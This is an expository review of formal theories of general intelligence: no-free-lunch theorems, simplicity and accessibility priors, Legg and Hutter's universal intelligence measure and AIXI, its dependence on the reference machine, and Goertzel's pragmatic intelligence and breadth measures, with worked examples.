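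Favouring simpler problems helps much less in search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) shows that giving more weight to problems with shorter programs gives some search algorithms an advantage, but that no computable algorithm can do much better than random search.

One reason is that a function can be easy to describe but hard to search. Take a function that is 0 everywhere except at one of a million inputs. Specifying that input takes about twenty bits, which cuts the function's weight by a factor of about a million. But there are a million such functions, so together they keep a substantial share of the weight. Finding the exception takes about half a million tries on average, whatever the strategy.

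One search algorithm can also outperform another on average only if the weighting is uneven in a particular way. Everitt and colleagues cite a proof by Igel and Toussaint that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if functions with the same values in a different order have equal weight. The weights in the three-input example meet this condition, since 001, 010 and 100 each have weight 1, as do 011, 101 and 110. So the weights that raised "same again" to 8 out of 12 don't help someone decide where to look for a 1.

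### Real data and neural networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real problems are simple in this sense. Random labels can almost never be compressed. If a dataset's labels can be stored in much less space by using a trained network, even after counting the space for the network, they are almost certainly not random. The researchers found such savings for standard image datasets and for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

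They also found that neural networks favour simplicity. They turned tables, including records of airline delays, into images and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised well even though neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random settings, favoured repetitive strings made up of two symbols.

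Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simple answers can replace many specialised ones. They think people could also automate the choice of learner. They calculate that if someone tested 100 million candidates on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a 99 per cent probability that its measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The field has moved in this direction, with one type of network, the transformer, taking over tasks in language, vision and tabular data that once had separate methods.

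This is good evidence that networks suit many of the problems people give them, but weaker evidence about problems in general, because people tend to compile datasets where they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, so they can't capture some patterns that very short programs can generate. Reasoning models have since loosened that limit by writing out intermediate steps.

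Real inputs are also less varied than the theorems allow. In a standard textbook version, a learner can fail badly unless it has seen a large share of all possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) replaces that requirement with one based on how widely the inputs are actually spread. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static and hardly ever occur, so a learner may need far fewer examples than the number of possible images suggests.

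Some researchers in optimisation still use the theorems to argue for specialised methods. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) cites them when it calls the idea of a best overall algorithm meaningless, and recommends designing algorithms for particular classes of problem. This is correct if the alternative is designing for every possible problem, but the theorems don't imply that the classes should be narrow. All problems with a short program also form a class, though Everitt and colleagues' result suggests that this class is too broad to help much in search.

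### Simplicity and accessibility

Lattimore and Hutter describe their preference for simplicity as universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, now think simplicity alone can't provide this neutrality, because any weighting of problems amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. They therefore ask of Goldblum and colleagues' argument, "low complexity relative to what, and why"?

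The series 2, 4, 6, 8 had an obvious continuation and an odd one. The usual advice, to choose from a small family of formulas such as straight lines, doesn't settle which continuation to choose, because the odd formula belongs to an equally small family. The formulas in that family share its higher-power terms and differ only in the straight-line part. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a similar example.

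Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. A piece of information is accessible if a short program can produce it using everything already available, such as the contents of the internet. *Hamlet* is long, but a short command will download it. No command will download next year's sports results. They then consider an ideal predictor that weights programs by accessibility, and compare its errors, measured in bits, with those of any rival:

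ideal predictor's loss − rival's loss ≤ extra information in the rival about the data + a constant

A rival program that does 100 bits better must therefore contain roughly 100 bits of information about the data that the ideal predictor had no access to. Nobody could write such a program except by luck.

This is the best answer so far to why anyone should prefer simple explanations, but the theorem guarantees only that no realistic rival would do much better than the ideal predictor, which may still predict badly. No computer can run the ideal predictor exactly. For every predictor that a computer can run, another of about the same speed confidently predicts the opposite, and on some data the first does worse than the second by an unlimited amount.

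### One system for all structured problems

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is better than the others whatever the world is like. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) notes that general intelligence would be futile if the theorems applied to the real world. But the theorems don't rule out a single system that does well on every structured problem, because structured problems are a tiny share of all possible problems.

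With a million inputs and two labels, there are 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible functions. Fewer than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰ of them have programs shorter than 1,000 bits. Suppose a learner considers only these and picks any that fits 70,000 random examples. If the true function is one of them, the learner will almost certainly mislabel no more than about 1 per cent of the inputs. By Wolpert's theorem, its average performance across all the other functions must then be worse than chance. Those functions outnumber the ones with short programs by more than 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to one, so the average loss on each is far too small to notice.

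Nobody could use this learner, because it might have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. The theorems cover the number of examples and evaluations but not computing time, where Newell's trade-off matters most. Real systems still have good reason to specialise, usually because computation is limited.

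## Universal intelligence and the weighting of environments

Legg and Hutter's measure extends the preference for simplicity from learners that predict to agents that act. The choice of reference machine matters far more for acting than for predicting. Some choices can turn a measure that covers every computable environment into a test of a single skill.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

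Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, and each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. An environment with a complexity of ten bits therefore has a weight of 1/1,024. V(μ, π) is the value of agent π in environment μ.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Otherwise an endless game could give an infinite total reward, and two agents that both collected it could not be compared. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and 0.004 if it is a hundred away. The agent then has little reason to plan beyond about twenty rounds. Legg and Hutter thought this unacceptable because, whatever the discount factor,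 some tasks require planning further ahead. Capping the total reward instead allows the timing of rewards to differ between environments.

The weights also add up to no more than 1. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so a series of coin tosses fed into the machine can begin with at most one valid program. The chance that it begins with a given program of K bits is 2^(−K). Because these outcomes exclude one another, their chances total at most 1. With both limits, every score lies between 0 and 1.

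Simple environments get more weight because an agent has seen only part of its environment and must guess the rest, and the sensible guess is the simplest one that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game played for twenty $10 notes. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and the player wins the note only by saying yes. An intelligent player has learned to say yes every time by the thirteenth note, but in this game a player who says yes to the thirteenth is shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. The first player still scores higher overall, because the same game without the gun has a shorter program and so gets more weight.

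Complexity in this sense is not the same as difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure that takes a long program to describe, yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### From random actions to planning

An agent that acts at random gets a low score, though not zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue also scores low. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1,000) to the score, which is negligible. An agent that gets just 0.1 more reward than Deep Blue in one game with a ten-bit program gains about 0.0001 over Deep Blue, far more than perfect chess adds.

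Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that can make such gains. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Most environments have some regularity that the learner can exploit this way, so it outranks both the random agent and Deep Blue.

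The basic learner still misses simple patterns. One environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, and the basic learner can't learn this because its table doesn't include its previous action. A second learner that remembers two rounds can. Both fail in another environment, which models a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives nothing, but sliding down in round k, after climbing in the round before, gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests receives a total reward of 1/16, while one that climbs at every opportunity receives 1/3. A third learner, which looks two rewards ahead, discovers that climbing is better and ranks higher still.

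So the measure ranks these agents sensibly, with breadth, memory and foresight all raising the score. Legg and Hutter were less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they thought some learning algorithms might do better than people across all computable environments.

### AIXI

In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced its history so far and gives each a probability based on the program's length. It then works out how much reward to expect from each possible action, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It learns by ruling out programs that contradict its history as that history grows.

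For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history of an agent with two buttons. Under both, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 each round. The right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the other, which is two bits longer. The longer program is therefore a quarter as likely, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With n rounds left, pressing left every time gives a total reward of 0.5n. Pressing right once, and then whichever button is better, gives 0.6n − 0.4 on average. AIXI therefore tries the right button if more than four rounds remain. It experiments only when it expects the information to increase its total reward, and has no separate instruction to explore.

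No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require working out which programs fit the history. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as computable in the limit, which means a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. Leike proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that AIXI doesn't meet even this standard, although agents that do almost as well can.

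An ordinary program can also get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for enough early rounds in a table. Since the total reward is limited, the remaining rounds hardly matter. This doesn't help build such an agent, because filling in the table would require computing AIXI's moves.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world beyond its prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, therefore warn against comparing it with a trained language model. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the model's design and training procedure, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. They accept that a specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually do better as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

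### Computation, luck and easy questions

The measure does not account for computing time, although it gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data. With two actions and ten possible observations per round, an agent that plans a hundred rounds ahead has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of actions and observations to consider. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Hibbard agreed with Pei Wang that the definition should include limited resources.

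Hibbard also objected that early luck in simple environments can affect an agent's score more than skill in hard ones. A lucky guess that adds 0.01 to an agent's value in an environment with a ten-bit program raises its score about 10,000 times as much as a perfect result in one with a thirty-bit program. The problem gets worse if early rounds carry most of the weight in every environment, because in a complicated one even the best agent is still learning when those rounds end. Legg and Hutter's version partly avoids this because each environment sets the timing of its own rewards, and Hibbard proposed a similar remedy.

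Hibbard also argued that favouring short programs makes sense when a scientist wants a program that explains some data, but that programs in the measure are problems for an agent to solve. Longer problems tend to be harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. He conceded that the weights must eventually shrink if the set of environments is infinite, and that short programs would come up more often if an agent's environment were picked by chance.

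The measure is universal in what it covers, but because the total weight of the environments is finite, a finite set of them determines nearly all of the score for any reference machine. The choice of machine determines which environments are in that set.

### Half the weight on one environment

Hibbard proved that for any chosen environment, some reference machine gives it half of the total weight and leaves almost nothing for the rest. The proof builds the machine. Take an ordinary reference machine and any environment, say chess against a strong opponent, and define a new machine as follows:

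- The one-digit program "1" produces the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with ten zeros produces whatever the old machine would have produced from the remaining digits.
- Every other program produces nothing.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run any of the old machine's programs with ten extra bits added. But the chosen environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than before, which divides its weight by 1,024. The old weights added up to at most 1, so the other environments' new weights total less than 0.001.

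A specialist that always wins the maximum reward in the chosen environment has a value of 1 there, so it scores at least 0.5 even if it fails at everything else. An agent that has a value of 0.6 in the chosen environment and does perfectly in every other computable environment gets 0.3 from the first and less than 0.001 from the rest, for a total below 0.301. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue is far more intelligent on this machine than a system that plays chess moderately well and can do everything else.

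None of this contradicts the theorem that a change of machine alters complexity by at most the length of a translator. The translator that runs the new machine's programs on the old one must contain a description of chess, which makes it long, but its length is fixed. A rule that allows only simple machines would exclude the new machine, because building in chess makes it complicated. The rule would be much less effective against a machine that favours some very simple environment.

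### The dogmatic prior

Hibbard's machine distorts the scale, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen machine can also distort AIXI's behaviour. They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, however foolish, some prior makes AIXI follow it. This prior makes it very probable that deviating from the policy leads to "hell", where AIXI gets no further reward. They call the prior dogmatic because it holds AIXI to an arbitrary policy in this way.

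The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior, which amounts to a weighted mixture of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from that policy. They give this "hell" environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

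If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Suppose the doctrine is "always press the left button", and AIXI expects, say, half the maximum reward from pressing left. Pressing right would give it nothing with a probability of 99 per cent, and at most the maximum reward otherwise, so the expected reward from pressing right is at most 1 per cent of the maximum. AIXI therefore presses left. As long as it keeps doing so, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same events, so experience cannot change the odds between them, and AIXI never learns that the right button would have given twice the reward.

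AIXI will abandon the policy only if it expects less than ε in future reward from continuing. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, and AIXI follows a policy that gets only every third digit right, while blind guessing would get half of them right on average. One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which they describe as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

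Leike and Hutter describe a second bad prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime. It is based on a machine whose programs each start with a string of extra digits, one for each round of the agent's life. Each digit determines whether the machine passes on the agent's action in that round or swaps it for the opposite. All such strings have equal weight, so either action leads to the same mixture of outcomes, and all policies score equally. Hibbard had got equal scores by weighting finite machines equally, but this prior still covers all computable environments.

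### Any score for any agent

With the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter could produce almost any ranking.

| Held fixed | Chosen to suit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores close to the minimum |
| AIXI | The measure's reference machine | AIXI scores close to 0, though other agents can score close to 1 |
| Any computable policy | The measure's reference machine | The policy scores close to the maximum |

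The first result follows because some computable policy scores close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it. To prove the second, Leike and Hutter find AIXI's first move and put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes that move forever and rewards any other. Hibbard noticed in 2008 that such an environment could make another agent outscore AIXI. The third result applies even to a policy of doing nothing, which scores close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

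AIXI remains the top scorer if the measure and the agent use the same machine. This is true by definition, because AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior and the measure is expected reward under that same prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise defines AIXI as the best agent relative to a given prior. The paper's own agent predicts future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, but it also starts with a prior over predictors.

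### Pareto optimality

One of AIXI's claimed merits didn't depend on how environments are weighted. In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that this doesn't set AIXI apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal among computable environments.

No agent B can improve on an agent A in this sense. If B receives more reward than A in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. We can then construct an environment that replays that history and gives the maximum reward for ever if the next action is the one A would take, and no reward for ever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program has to store only a finite history and one action. A receives more reward than B there, so B does not improve on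 A. The same argument works when A does nothing or acts at random. The result resembles Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker no-free-lunch theorem, which says that every learner does badly somewhere that another does well.

### Prediction and action

Changing the universal machine can worsen predictions only by a limited amount. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the standard result that the probabilities two universal machines give to any string of zeros and ones differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string. For a sequence that some program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. Changing the machine lengthens that program by no more than the length of a translator between the two machines, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes, even over an endless sequence.

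The protection works because a predictor is shown the right answer whatever it predicted. If it assigns 99 per cent probability to a false theory, the theory soon makes wrong predictions and loses that probability. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong for ever. It can't test them all, because one wrong action may be irreversible. A false belief that causes a predictor to make a few errors may therefore cause an agent to lose nearly all the reward it could have had. This is why Leike and Hutter concluded that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

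Even for prediction, a guarantee up to "a constant factor" can be very weak. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on environments drawn with one machine's weights and tested on environments drawn with another's. The guarantee keeps the same form, but if the translator is c bits long, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. For a 100-bit translator, that is about 10⁶⁰.

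### The search for a natural machine

Many dogmatic machines are surely contrived, but nobody has managed to define the "natural" machines that are supposed to behave well. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller in 2010. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with machines that are easy to simulate turning up more often, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each, but no stable set of shares exists.

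Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. Judging by their figures, the requirement would also rule out machines that enforce complicated doctrines but could allow machines that enforce simple ones. With ε at 0.01, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only seven extra bits. In the other direction, the translator's length depends mainly on the doctrine, and "do nothing" has a very short program.

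Ebtekar and colleagues propose that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a convention, while continuing to write programs in whatever languages they like. Agreement would let people compare results, as a standard metre does, but it wouldn't show that the agreed machine weights environments well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some class of machines is natural, it can't allow arbitrary weights on machines or on mixtures of predictors.

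### Turning the measure into a test

Legg and Hutter suggested that a tester could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environment each one describes, and average the results. The tester could also work through programs from short to long, but would have to reset the agent's memory between programs in case it learned their order.

Legg and Joel Veness followed the random method in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They sampled programs in BF, a tiny programming language. Short programs came up more often, so nobody had to calculate K. They also balanced rewards and penalties so that an agent acting at random would score in the middle of the scale. The test shows that the measure can guide real experiments. It can't be used to decide which machine is right, because using BF means choosing one, and what the test rewards depends on what short BF programs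 do.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine and ordinary English as its programming language, rather than a minimal language with no knowledge. In his test, a system must continue a series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule for this series would have to include a map on a minimal machine, whereas "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough for a language model.

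An item's difficulty is the fewest bits needed to encode a hint that leads the reference model to the right continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes on the way. A hint takes few bits if the model assigns its wording a high probability. The token term makes difficulty depend on computation, which Legg and Hutter's measure ignores. Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. Across twelve language models, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the scale predicts quite well which items systems will fail.

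The choice of machine still matters. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's expected success falls to a third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 as the reference, the figures are 97 and 125, which reverses the ranking. The reversal is partly due to the items, since each reference model certified a different set. Hernández-Orallo says he has only partly addressed the subjectivity, and he acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. His test also avoids the problem with action, because someone continuing a series has no actions to leave untried. It is a promising way to measure prediction by human standards, but it abandons neutrality between human knowledge and other kinds.

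### Adding exploration

If AIXI fails because it never tests its pessimistic beliefs, making it explore more could help. In 2013, Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose average reward converges to that of the best policy in any computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that environment were real, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior, such an agent would eventually pick an environment without a hell and press the right button.

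If the hell is real, the agent then stays there. Leike and Hutter note that Lattimore's agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee can also mean little, because an agent in an inescapable trap, where every action yields equally little reward, meets the standard by doing as well as anyone could from that point on. To show that a Thompson sampler's losses grow more slowly than the time it has been running, Leike had to assume that the environment lets agents recover from their mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for many video games but much less so for a laboratory or a mountain road.

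Exploration also fixes the agent but not the measure, because the weights in the formula still depend on the reference machine as much as before. An agent that explores more than AIXI can't score higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine, and an agent guaranteed to perform well in the distant future can still have a poor total score.

### Weakness in place of simplicity

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the problem to the separation between an agent's mind and the world it acts in. AIXI interprets the world through its own machine, which may differ from the one the measure uses. Bennett describes both the agent and its surroundings with a single finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false, which removes the need to choose an interpreter between them.

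Bennett also replaces simplicity with what he calls weakness. A rule's weakness is the number of possible statements in the vocabulary that are compatible with it. The agent should choose the weakest rule that fits the examples, because it commits the agent to the least. The weakest rule needn't be the shortest. In one of his illustrations, a rule with one condition holds in two of six cases, while a rule with two conditions holds in four. Both fit the examples, and he would choose the second.

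Bennett tested the idea on binary arithmetic with four digits of input and four of output. A program saw some of the sixteen possible cases and chose either the weakest or the shortest rule that fitted them. For addition, after fourteen cases, the weakest rule was right about all sixteen in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. After six cases, the rates were 11 and 10 per cent. For multiplication, after fourteen cases, the rates were 46 and 21 per cent.

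These results are good evidence that brevity is not the only useful preference, at least in very small problems. They don't support the claim to objectivity. Bennett's proof assumes that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely, on the grounds that the task is arbitrary. The no-free-lunch debate showed that equal weights are a substantial assumption. The vocabulary also determines which tasks exist and how many statements a rule is compatible with, so adding facts to it can change which rule is weakest.

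*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" and defines the vocabulary as the set of distinctions a body can make. This gives the vocabulary a physical basis, which is an advantage over an arbitrary machine. It also means that two agents with different bodies have no obvious common scale.

### A relative measure

Leike and Hutter themselves concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. This seems the most defensible position. The formula still explains what a general learner has to do, and it gives a definite ranking once someone has chosen the machine. But it doesn't determine which machine to choose, much as the coin game didn't determine how often an agent would meet bent coins.

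Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, now say their use of the measure "is not literal". They take from it the idea of a continuous scale on which intelligence means doing well over wider and wider sets of tasks. For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks of present and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A gentler option is to keep every task but change the weights, which is equivalent to choosing another reference machine. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data as possible from interesting sources.

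Someone then has to decide which tasks and sources are interesting. Goertzel's modified measure makes that decision part of the definition by weighting environments according to how likely an agent is to encounter them.

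## Pragmatic general intelligence and the measurement of breadth

People and practical AI systems are general to some extent, but they also suit particular surroundings and goals. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes definitions meant to capture this mixture. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, these definitions don't fix how much weight each environment gets. The paper also proposes ways to measure how widely a system's competence is spread and how much computation it uses.

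### Weights for environments and goals

In Legg and Hutter's framework the environment sets the task. Goertzel separates the two, because people can pursue many goals in one place. A robot in a kitchen might have to cook, clean or find a spoon. His agent therefore receives a goal along with its observations, and the goal determines its rewards. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives this formula for the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π:

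Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. Goertzel calls each combination of the three a context.

- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. Making soup can count for a lot in a kitchen and for nothing in a library.
- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 otherwise. One minute is too short to judge soup.
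- V is the total reward the agent can expect in that period.

If the environment weights are Legg and Hutter's and each environment has only one goal, the result is close to their measure. One difference is that time periods have no weights of their own. A goal that makes sense over an hour counts again for every hour the agent exists, so the sum can be infinite. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum is finite.

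Goertzel presents the formula as an exact version of his old phrase about achieving complex goals in complex environments, with the weights measuring complexity. The match is loose, because the phrase implies that complex goals should count for more, but a very complex goal hardly counts if the weights favour simple or common ones. The choice of weights is also the largest arbitrary decision in the formula. In 2002 Goertzel had written that formalising the phrase would involve "a number of arbitrary decisions", and he wasn't sure how much it would add.

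### A specialist, a generalist and a feeble agent

A small example shows how much the results depend on the weights. It uses Goertzel's formulas, but the example and the difficulties drawn from it are not his. Suppose there are three contexts: playing chess, finding a room in an unfamiliar building, and answering a customer's questions. Each has one goal and one period, and every agent uses one unit of resources in each.

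| Agent | Chess | Building | Questions | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Breadth with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.57 bits |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 bits |
| Feeble agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.58 bits |

With equal weights, the generalist scores higher than the specialist. The specialist overtakes it when chess has more than about 53 per cent of the weight, and wins easily at 90 per cent, although neither agent has changed. This isn't a mistake in the formula, because Goertzel intended the scores to depend on the choice of weights. But it means that the system with the most "pragmatic general intelligence" may be one that nobody would call general.

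*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey by Bennett, describes a way of ranking agents without weights. One agent ranks above another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This works well when one agent is better all round, but otherwise it often gives no ranking. For example, a chess program and a Go program can't be ranked because each can do something the other can't. Where competence comes in degrees, the comparison also needs a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the generalist completes all three tasks and the specialist only one, but with a pass mark of 0.6, the generalist completes none and the specialist ranks higher.

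### Breadth as entropy

Goertzel measures breadth separately. For each context, he divides the agent's value by the resources it used and multiplies the result by the context's weight. He then divides each of these products by their total, which turns them into shares p that add up to 1. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread across contexts. It is zero when one context has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. With equal weights, the specialist's shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.57 bits. The generalist's shares of a third each give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three contexts.

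The feeble agent also gets 1.58 bits, because breadth doesn't depend on how good an agent is. Goertzel intended this too, and describes breadth as largely independent of capability. The specialist would therefore reach maximum breadth if it lost its ability to play chess, because it would then score 0.05 in everything. In the abstract of the 2010 paper, Goertzel promises a rigorous distinction between general and narrow AI. Breadth alone can't provide a useful one, but it can when read alongside the overall score.

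The weights also affect breadth, which is a more serious difficulty. If chess has a weight of 0.9, the generalist's breadth falls to 0.57 bits, even though it is equally competent in all three contexts. The maximum breadth now goes to an agent that is very poor in the most important context, with a value of 0.05 at chess and 0.9 in the other two, because its low value at chess exactly cancels the high weight.

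Breadth also depends on how someone divides the contexts. Suppose the weights are equal again, but chess is split into four variants that share its weight equally. Each agent plays all four variants as well as it played chess. Their overall scores don't change, but the specialist's breadth rises to 2.37 bits and the generalist's only to 2.25. The specialist now appears broader because most of its competence lies in the context that was split.

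One possible repair is to measure how far the agent's shares p depart from the weights w, using Σ p × log₂(p/w). The generalist then scores zero, meaning no departure, whatever the weights and however finely someone divides chess. The specialist scores 1.02 bits with equal weights, both before and after the split. The feeble agent still ties with the generalist, so level still needs a separate measure.

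### Dividing by resources

Legg and Hutter left computing resources out of their definition. Goertzel's "efficient" version accounts for them by dividing the value in each context by Q, the amount of resources used. Q combines memory, processing time and energy into one number, which requires choosing how to weight them against each other. An agent's resource use may vary, so the formula averages 1/Q over all the amounts the agent might use.

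Among systems of similar ability, this sensibly favours the one that uses fewer resources. But it can also favour a trivial system that uses almost none. If the feeble agent still uses one unit in each context and the generalist needs ten, the feeble agent scores 0.1 and the generalist 0.05. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing and uses almost no resources can score higher than both.

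The averaging causes another problem. An agent that always uses 100 units on a task and always succeeds scores 0.01. If it instead gives up after one unit in half of its attempts, its value falls to 0.5, but the average of 1/Q rises from 0.01 to 0.505. Its score therefore rises to about 0.25, which makes it about 25 times as intelligent by this measure. Calculating the reward per unit for each attempt and then averaging would lower the score to 0.005 and fix this problem, though agents that use few units would still have an advantage.

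Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against the agent's other goals. The weak agent that uses few resources and the capable one that uses many would then each be better in one respect, so neither would rank above the other. This seems better, although it gives up the single score. Goertzel doesn't consider that much of a loss, since he thinks that no single number can measure intelligence as a whole and that achieving goals is only one aspect of it.

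### Choosing weights for creatures like us

Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, acknowledge that any definition of this kind depends on who defines the complexity measure. In their view, the details don't matter on a very large scale, but real intelligence always works on a medium scale. They add that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language for describing the world, and that the rest is "mathematical crunching". If so, a definition that fixes the language in advance leaves out much of intelligence.

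*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. The page adds that no mature formal theory of generality exists, because nobody knows how to quantify the challenges and environments. Goertzel's formula includes terms for those quantities but does not specify them.

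Goertzel and Monroe also argue that any system with finite resources will be better at some things than others, and that physics seems to rule out infinite resources. A totally general intelligence is therefore a fiction, though perhaps a useful one in mathematics. They give the example of humans, who are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions.

The example shows that weightings differ in how far they reflect human limits. In three dimensions an object can turn in three independent planes, and in 17 dimensions it can turn in 136. Nobody can picture that, but a program that simulates moving objects can treat the number of dimensions as a setting, and changing it from 3 to 17 might add only four bits. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, the 17-dimensional world would then count a sixteenth as much as the three-dimensional one, which is a large weight for an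 environment no one will ever encounter.

In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposes his own human-like weights, called the embodied communication prior. It measures how simple something is by how easily agents in a community can communicate it to one another. The agents have bodies, share a world, and have similar senses and ways of acting. One person can teach another to tie a shoelace by doing it slowly, although a program that ties shoelaces would be long. A short program can compute the millionth digit of pi, but no one can convey that digit by pointing or demonstrating.

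Goertzel argues that this prior also partly explains the structure of human minds. People communicate skills, facts and experiences in different ways, and have another way of directing each other's attention. With some further assumptions about what they communicate, he derives separate but interacting forms of memory for these kinds of knowledge. In 2017, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a more abstract "consciousness prior", which favours descriptions of the world in which a few factors matter most. Goertzel thinks this prior is sensible and fits how working memory operates, but doesn't go far enough towards a human-like mind.

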